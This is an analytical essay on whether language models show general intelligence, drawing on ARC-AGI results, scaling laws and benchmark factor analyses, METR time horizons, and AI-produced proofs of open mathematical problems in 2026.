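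The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the player has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works, and plan.

People find the puzzles manageable but not trivial. Solim LeGris and colleagues reported in 2024 that people averaged about 64% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle in the second version was solved within two attempts by at least two people. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games in the third version, though this doesn't mean any one person solved them all.

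Chollet said in early 2024 that language models could not adapt to novelty without help such as a search loop. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not. He suspected that it was searching through possible chains of thought, which would fit the exception he had made for models with such help.

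A much simpler system also did fairly well on the first version. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles, including the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles. Training used no ordinary text and took 1.5 hours on one graphics card. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A moderate score on the first version is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence. The same system scored only 7% on the second version.

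Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's best score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, when four teams passed 85%. The winning score came from a hidden part of the test, so the system can't have memorized the answers (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, an open model that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard using four modest graphics cards for twelve hours without internet access. Several agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another revised the results. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 75.56%, with agents that tried short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. None of the training used the test games.

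The best commercial models have gone further on the third version, but their scores depend heavily on the software around them. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries only the notes it saves from one move to the next. Other setups, called provider adapters, also preserve its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7%, about $26,000 | 99.9%, about $19,000 |
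| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

The costs come from ARC Prize and cover the whole test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels when it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the game's rarity alone does not explain the low official score. People also keep their memories between moves, so the adapter scores are arguably the fairer ones to compare with human scores.

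ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it met this standard for learning these games, if we count only actions and ignore the money spent and the model's earlier training. The foundation is now preparing a fourth version of its test, which is about inventing new ideas. The disputed ability has changed from adapting to anything new, to adapting efficiently, to inventing. Building a harder test is reasonable when models pass the old one, but these results count heavily against Chollet's 2024 claim, which was about adapting to novelty.

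### Right answers by the wrong route

A high score on new puzzles could still mislead us if the models solve them in a way the designers didn't intend. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example is also the one nearest the top. A solver that keeps the top shape will be right whenever the same is true of the test grid. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models relied on surface-level shortcuts in puzzles of this type, even when their scores were very high.

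Unlike a rare format, which can hide an ability that a model has, a shortcut can make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which Mitchell recommends methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, and brings up Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans was watching for small movements in the person asking the question, which a psychologist revealed by using questioners who didn't know the answer. The equivalent check for the grid puzzle is to put the largest shape at the bottom.

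Asking a model for its reasons is less reliable than these tests. Subbarao Kambhampati's group found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its accuracy on a formal task. Other researchers reported that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models' chains of thought had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati still thinks that such models work by approximate retrieval, and that the chain of thought helps with the retrieval.

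Shortcuts probably explain less of the success on ARC-AGI-3 than on the grid puzzles. A player who has learned a coincidence instead of the rule will usually get stuck at a later level where the coincidence no longer holds. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. Those notes could be as unreliable as any other chain of thought. But a plan based on wrong rules would tend to waste moves, and Astra used fewer moves than most people.

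### Does rarity still predict failure?

People also make more mistakes on unfamiliar versions of a task. Few adults could add quickly in base 9, so GPT-4's drop doesn't by itself distinguish it from a person. The narrow account predicts that rarity will hurt models more than people, and testing this requires a comparison of two drops:

$$(M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{rare}}) - (H_{\text{familiar}} - H_{\text{rare}}),$$

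where $M$ is the model's accuracy and $H$ is people's. GPT-4's drop in base 9 was about 60 points. If people given the same time fell from 98% to 75%, the difference would be about 37 points. Wu and colleagues expected people to do well with enough time, but offered this as a hypothesis.

Two comparisons that did include people support the narrow account for models up to early 2025. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and in shuffled ones. People's scores stayed high on the shuffled versions, while the models' scores fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled versions if it was able to run code, which suggests that it had trouble with counting positions in the new alphabet rather than with seeing the analogy. Shojaee and colleagues point out that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an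 American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The 2025 problems were less likely to be in the models' training data.

Rarity predicts failure much less well for the models of late 2026. Hidden games with unknown rules are about as rare as test material gets, and the best models now complete nearly all of them when they can keep their reasoning. Rarity probably still matters when a model has to answer at once, as the illegal moves in random chess positions suggest, because the model has little opportunity to apply an unfamiliar rule step by step.

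Supporters of the narrow account can reply that companies may have trained these models on thousands of similar games, which nobody outside the companies can check. Supporters can also appeal to Cunningham's exception for rare tasks that break down into common ones, but if that exception covered exploring an unfamiliar game and guessing its rules, it would cover almost any problem.

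## Patterns across many models and tasks

An altered puzzle tests one ability at a time, but the explanations also differ on how abilities are related. If training produces one general problem-solving ability, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at law and programming. On the narrow fitting account, a model should improve at each subject only as its training data include more tasks of that kind. Researchers look for these patterns by collecting the scores of many models on many tests.

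### Falling loss and new abilities

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web text and found that their loss on new text followed a simple formula:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, split in the best way between model size and amount of text, and $C_c$ is a constant. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. The trend held as computation grew by a factor of 100 million, and the shape of the network hardly mattered.

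The models' loss was higher on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, than on web text, but the gap stayed roughly constant as both losses fell. This is consistent with the broad fitting account, though all these sources contain ordinary prose.

The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that the loss eventually approaches zero, and nobody can predict every name or turn of phrase in a text. Researchers therefore often add a floor:

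$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a description of the measured range, not as a universal law, because the slope can differ between ranges.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak claim about scaling from a strong one. The weak claim is that the loss falls as a power of the computation. People who say that scaling works often also mean the strong claim, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly appear as the loss falls. The weak claim is easy to test, because the loss could stop falling, but it is of little interest unless a lower loss brings new abilities. They argue that nobody can test the strong claim, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when.

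Some abilities may also seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time scores 0.6%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score seems to jump, although the accuracy per token rose steadily. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps in the GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

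But supporters of the strong claim can drop the word "unexpectedly" and make forecasts. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made such forecasts in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they accurately predicted when stronger models would show some of the abilities that others had called emergent. They also predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. So at least part of the strong claim is testable. But a successful forecast of this kind doesn't favor any of the three explanations, because it extends a curve and doesn't depend on what produces the ability.

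### One number for many tests

Ruan and colleagues could make these forecasts because models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. Psychologists have known the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence explained it. The usual way to measure the pattern is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers, called the first principal component, and to calculate its share of all the variation. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, and $r$ is not negative, this share is

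$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

With four unrelated tests it is 25%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is 92.5%.

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 openly available models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the training computation. Families differed mainly in how much ability they gained from a given amount of computation.

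Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. But all the tests were verbal or mathematical, and none was a good test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Ilić and Gignac therefore left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

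The research group Epoch AI turned the pattern into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is now the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of about 145, so a model at 140 should score about 25% on it and a model at 150 about 72%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, if other models link their tests.

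Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do, but it still predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. Separately, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as its rank on another coding benchmark would be.

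### Thomson's dice

Holders of the general-intelligence account expected scores to rise together. But Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, had found in the 1910s that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replaced schoolboys' minds with dice. Each boy's score on a test was the sum of several dice, and some dice counted towards more than one test. If two tests use $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and have $s$ of them in common, the correlation between them is

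$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

Thomson designed ten imaginary tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each, so no die affected all ten. Thomson and a group of students then threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The correlations passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than a thousand boys to begin to tell this arrangement from one with a real general factor.

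We can do the same with language models. Suppose five skills vary independently between models, and each of five tests needs a different four of them. Any two tests then share three skills, so their correlation is $3/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.75$. This is slightly above the average that Ilić and Gignac found, even though no skill is needed for every test.

Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's shared elements are only general ability divided into parts. This is a fair criticism of Thomson's later theory, in which every element could contribute to any test, but it doesn't apply to the 1916 experiment, where each die was irrelevant to at least half the tests. Thomson also claimed only to have found that the correlations can't establish general ability, not to have disproved it.

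Language models have another source of correlation that the dice lack. A company with more computing power and more text can improve its model at history and at programming in the same year, even if neither skill helps the other. Cunningham's lookup-table theory explains the correlations in this way. Time has a similar effect, because later models are better than early ones at nearly everything.

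Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time by comparing each model with the trend for its release date. Across 19 models and five tests, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Time therefore doesn't fully explain the correlations, but differences in budgets and data could explain what remains.

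Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The fall could mean that models had begun to specialize, but I would not put much weight on it. The later group contained only four models, and many of them scored close to the maximum on the older tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

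Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, one "deep" and one "contingent". In the deep world, a single ability governs all the scores, so raising it improves them all. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. The scores look almost the same in both worlds. The best clue is a small second component in the scores, which is high for models that do well as agents but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, whose developer had concentrated on programming agents. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the extra skill at agent tasks did not bring extra skill at mathematics.

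Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reply in *On the Measure of a Model* that we can call a model general without settling this. They define generality by how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks, whatever produces the performance. That definition is enough for comparing products, but it doesn't help predict a model's score on a new kind of task, where the deep and contingent worlds would differ most.

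### The length of tasks

Another way to compare models is by how long a task they can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at just under an hour and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. As of late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

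The horizon is closely related to the general factor. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. They estimated that the best models' scores were rising by 0.55 a year on their scale. Under their formula, this multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, which means it doubles about every four months.

A small improvement in per-step reliability can greatly increase the horizon. If errors compound as LeCun assumed, a model that gets 99% of steps right has about an even chance of completing 70 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 700. Someone who looked only at single-step accuracy might think progress had stalled.

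LeCun's argument correctly implies that a given model that doesn't repair its errors will fail more often on longer tasks. It doesn't imply a limit for later models, because developers can keep lowering the error rate. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, which is the growth METR observed. LeCun treated the error rate as something that only a major redesign could fix, and the growth in the horizon is strong evidence against that.

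The assumption of one fixed error rate also fits individual models badly. It implies that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those where it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, those tasks would be about 93 minutes long, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The model failed at some fairly short tasks and completed some very long ones, so length can't be all that makes a task hard for it. It may have repaired many of its mistakes on the long tasks, and some tasks may contain a step it can't do.

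The second reason, given in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, is that a long task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include one that is rare in the training data. Researchers could check this by running the same task repeatedly. If accidental slips cause half of the attempts to fail, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97% of the time, but if the model lacks a necessary skill, all five will fail.

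### Where progress is uneven

METR's tasks mostly have results that a program can check, but much paid work does not. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

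Astra had completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, but it failed about four in five of these projects. This difference is compatible with a single general ability, since the projects may be harder. But ordinary professionals originally did the projects, and few of those professionals could have done competition mathematics at the level of these models.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Whether the gap is growing depends on how we measure it. Measured in percentage points, the gap must shrink once models score 100% on a verifiable test and their scores on open-ended work keep rising. It may grow if we compare the hardest tasks of each kind that models can do, but nobody has a common scale of difficulty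 for the two.

The narrow fitting account most clearly implies that models will improve most on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can have a model attempt these tasks millions of times and reinforce the successful attempts, so it gets far more practice on them. To judge a business plan or an architect's drawing, developers need human raters or another model, which cost more or are less reliable. Ruthenis made the same prediction in *A Bear Case*, on the grounds that language models lack general intelligence. People who think models have general intelligence expect skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. The broad fitting account allows for either result, and the agency account has no bearing on which abilities improve first.

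The unevenness supports both the narrow account and Ruthenis's view, but neither easily explains the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. If the rise came from training on mathematics and code, those skills carried over to open-ended work, contrary to Ruthenis's forecast. It may instead have come from training on similar projects. Epoch AI notes that developers have invested heavily in practice environments for particular industries, and doubts that anything in principle prevents them from covering every kind of task this way. In that case, models could keep improving at nearly everything, but developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

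Researchers could find out which happened by comparing a model's work on open-ended projects before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. The comparison would be most informative for a kind of project that no developer had reason to train on.

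## Solutions to open mathematical problems

Nobody has published a solution to an open problem, so a model that solves one can't have copied the answer from its training data. If the narrow fitting account is right, models should fail at tasks like these. In 2026, AI systems solved many major open problems in mathematics. Scientific American had earlier reported that AI was "still nowhere near" solving such problems.

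The test works only if the problem is really open. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that many early AI "solutions" to problems posed by Paul Erdős were already in the literature. By May 2026, Gowers had watched ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produce PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

A solution can also be new even if all its parts were already known. For example, a proof might combine five known theorems from three fields. If the model's training data contained all five, only their selection and order are new. For each result, we therefore need to know which parts already existed and how hard it was to see that they could be combined.

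### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A fine square grid gives many such pairs. If neighboring points are $1/5$ apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because $25 = 0^2 + 5^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$, giving about $6n$ pairs. If the spacing is $1/\sqrt{65}$, each has 16 others at distance 1, giving about $8n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids, in the sense that for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs is below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for all sufficiently large $n$.

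If we write the point $(a,b)$ as the complex number $a+bi$, we can see why the grid works and what limits it. The prime 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$, and 13 factors as $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair gives $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$, and both numbers have squared length 65. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of directions. But the primes get larger, so the grid must grow much faster than the number of directions.

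In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by replacing these complex numbers with numbers from larger systems, called number fields. The proof needed an infinite tower of such fields with the right properties, which an established branch of algebra called class field theory provides. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that the model's construction has $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, with $\varepsilon$ around $10^{-38}$. This is enough to refute the conjecture, but $n^{\varepsilon}$ reaches 2 only when $n$ has about $3 \times 10^{37}$ digits. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, so that $n^{\varepsilon}$ reaches 2 when $n$ has 22 digits.

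A reader in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) quotes Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, on why people had missed the construction. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think the grid construction worth extending to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the argument. If one in ten of the people who might have tried met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would have met all four.

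Bloom attributes the result to the model's great patience and its knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Using known techniques in this way is recombination, but it goes well beyond retrieval. Most of the literature suggested that the conjecture was true, so a system that only reproduced the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it rather than disprove it.

OpenAI's announcement, which the same reader quotes, describes a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no added software for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. A general model's success favors the general-intelligence account, though such a model's training probably included a lot of practice in mathematics, among other subjects.

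### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, such as

$$F(x,y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, which takes $(u,v)$ to $(u - v^2, v)$. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

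By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating its Jacobian determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

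A rough count explains why. A polynomial of degree at most five in three variables has 56 coefficients, so a map with three such outputs has 168. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about $10^{80}$ maps. The determinant can have 454 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel.

The model must therefore have had some way of choosing where to look. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that it combined a learned intuition with an extensive computational search. This is plausible, but the finished formula is little evidence of how the model found it. A well-read searcher could have used decades of partial results to work out which maps to rule out, but could not have taken the counterexample from them, because nobody had found one.

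### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many simple constraints. Each variable takes a value from 0 to $k-1$, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. With $k=5$, for example, the constraints might be $y = x+1$, $z = y+1$ and $x = z+2$, with addition modulo 5. Together they imply $x = x+4$, which is impossible, so we can satisfy only two of the three.

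If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. We guess the value of one variable, work out the others linked to it, and need at most $k$ guesses. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes much harder when a few constraints have to fail. It states that, for large enough $k$, even telling puzzles in which we can satisfy 99% of the constraints from those in which we can satisfy at most 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation method is NP-hard too.

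OpenAI published a proof on October 6, 2026, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Proofs of this kind turn a known hard problem into a unique game. They encode each possible answer as a long table, then compare entries of the table before and after small random changes, called noise. The noise must rarely disturb a table that encodes a consistent answer, or the game would no longer be 99% satisfiable, but it must expose tables that don't encode one.

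Noise can change the output of one rule far more often than that of another. Flipping one of 101 random bits changes their majority only about 8% of the time, but it always changes their parity (whether an odd number of them are 1). OpenAI's far more elaborate construction has a similar property. Its noise rarely changes the honest rule's output but often changes the output of any sufficiently rich family of parity rules.

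*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), an AI-assisted survey of 38 of the 372 groups of papers that OpenAI published that day, found no earlier version of this construction. In 2018, three researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't connect them to the rest of an argument. The model kept the simpler test and changed the noise, so it could use an existing theorem unaltered. Much of the remaining proof also consists of published results.

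Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read the paper the evening it was released and told Aaronson, her husband, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code." The code was neither of the two that earlier proofs would have suggested. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help and thought a more natural proof might exist. Hers was a first impression, and Xie's search relied on a language model, but the two agree about which part was new.

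Specialists were already looking for new error-correcting codes, so the general strategy was not new, but the model's code achieved a stronger result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how rumors of the proof reached Dor Minzer of MIT on September 11. Three days later, Minzer and two graduate students posted a 95-page proof of the related but weaker 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) says their proof also used a new error-correcting code.

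According to Xie, the model took up the conjecture as a subgoal while working on a different question. Noticing that a task requires missing theory and then supplying it is a large part of what Ruthenis asked for in 2023.

### Proofs and counterexamples

In August 2026, Gowers asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether models are mainly good at finding counterexamples. The unit distance and Jacobian results fit this pattern, as did two results that OpenAI had just announced: the first non-sofic group, which group theorists had long sought, and a new lower bound in Ramsey theory. Models had also proved difficult theorems, but Gowers judged most of these less important than the best counterexamples.

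The October release allows a better test. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. Of the 372, 42% came with complete Lean certificates and only 21% were counterexamples.

Counterexamples could still be a model's best results if the other 79% were minor, so the prominent results matter most. Xie chose 38 groups of papers because their problems were famous. At least seven of these (about 18%) are counterexamples, which is close to the share in the whole release. Gowers's observation was accurate in August but no longer described the strongest results by October.

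Gowers preferred the explanation that models do well when wide knowledge and a great many attempts can lead to the solution, whether or not the result counts as a counterexample. He pointed out that mathematicians also have to find suitable objects within ordinary proofs, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. The Unique Games proof is still consistent with his explanation, because its central step was to construct a code with certain properties.

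The most famous of the October theorems concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes below $10^{24}$ to roughly $10^{21}$, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly $10^{12}$. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that "no one ever imagined" proving such a result without also proving the hypothesis.

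Schneier on Security mentions that Anthropic has also published Claude's work on proving the full hypothesis. The same article sorts AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. A proof of the hypothesis can only belong to the second group, but the classification is broad and the article does not analyse the argument. Leech and colleagues describe the October proof in more detail. The paper on that proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together.

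### Search and checking

In September OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speeds. The agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), this took 88 hours. The agents' combined working time was therefore about 880,000 hours, or roughly a century.

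If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof. But someone then has to find that proof among nearly 10,000 wrong ones. If human referees mistakenly accepted 1% of the wrong proofs, they would accept about 100 of them for each correct one. Lean makes so many attempts useful because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Agents are also more efficient when they share results than when they work independently, because one agent can build on a lemma that another has proved.

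*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) concerns a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Turturean chose the problem and built the software that coordinated copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The copies looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another, and Lean checked the result.

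Models can write the formal proofs as well. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize a theorem underlying MIP\*=RE, a famous result in quantum complexity. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. They also corrected some conditions and error bounds in the published human proof and improved one of the exponents. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release the next day because of a sign error, and repaired 14 others.

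A checker can't judge whether an idea is promising before the proof is finished. Gowers calls the ability to do this "nose", and thought in August that models had less of it than people. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often wrote that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded like progress at first, but after five such reductions the problem was no closer to being solved. He suspected that models don't learn to abandon bad ideas because published proofs leave out failed attempts and a fast system has less reason to be selective.

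The October results are evidence that language models have at least some ability to recognize which steps are promising. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Suppose a proof has 12 steps with ten plausible options at each, which makes $10^{12}$ possible paths. If testing a path takes 1,000 tokens, the model can test 20,000 paths with 20 million tokens. That is enough to cover the remaining paths only if it discards all but about two options at every step. So either the model discards bad options well, or these proofs had fewer uncertain steps than this example.

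### Recombination or new ideas

The first evidence for recombination is how experts react to AI proofs. Gowers says they are often amazed at first, then decide on closer inspection that a suitable expert with a small hint could have found the argument quite easily. In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Goldberg (2026) attributes much of the success to models having taken in all past mathematics, which no person can do. Goldberg's example of a prompt that solves real problems includes a suggestion to build on two earlier works, so the user sometimes supplies the hint.

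The Navier–Stokes result also had precursors in the work of human mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had found a related result for a simpler set of equations, and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their method, which OpenAI denies. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster in turn gave considerable credit to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen concludes that mathematicians should take communal pride in a model's original ideas.

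Xie's survey partly supports this reading. Several papers apply an established theorem in a field where Xie found no earlier use of it. Some papers also reconstruct earlier work without citing it. The table lists four results with Xie's provisional verdicts.

| Result | Older material in the proof | Xie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No zeros of the zeta function have a real part above 7/8 | Theory of cubic theta functions from 1977 | A combination, leaning new |
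| A pattern of signs attached to the whole numbers shows no correlation between pairs a fixed distance apart | A 2009 theorem about simple logic circuits | A combination, bordering on new |
| Five colors are too few to color the plane so that points one unit apart always differ | Ergodic theory and Fourier analysis | New |
| Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at most about $n^{9/4}$ steps | Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a tool for comparing such calculations | New as a proof of this kind of bound |

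Borderline cases make it hard to distinguish sharply between recombination and creativity. Seeing that a theorem about circuits settles a question about whole numbers is recombination, but it can also be the whole creative step. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), Aaronson allowed that GPT-5 might have seen a key idea in its training data, but said he would have called a student clever for suggesting it.

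Some results are hard to explain even as skillful use of the literature, because they contradict it. Quanta Magazine describes an AI's discovery of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Experts now think the paper was wrong.

Aaronson goes further and refers to clever new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results. But two days earlier he had written that humans seemed to understand almost none of the proofs yet, so this was more an expectation than a finding.

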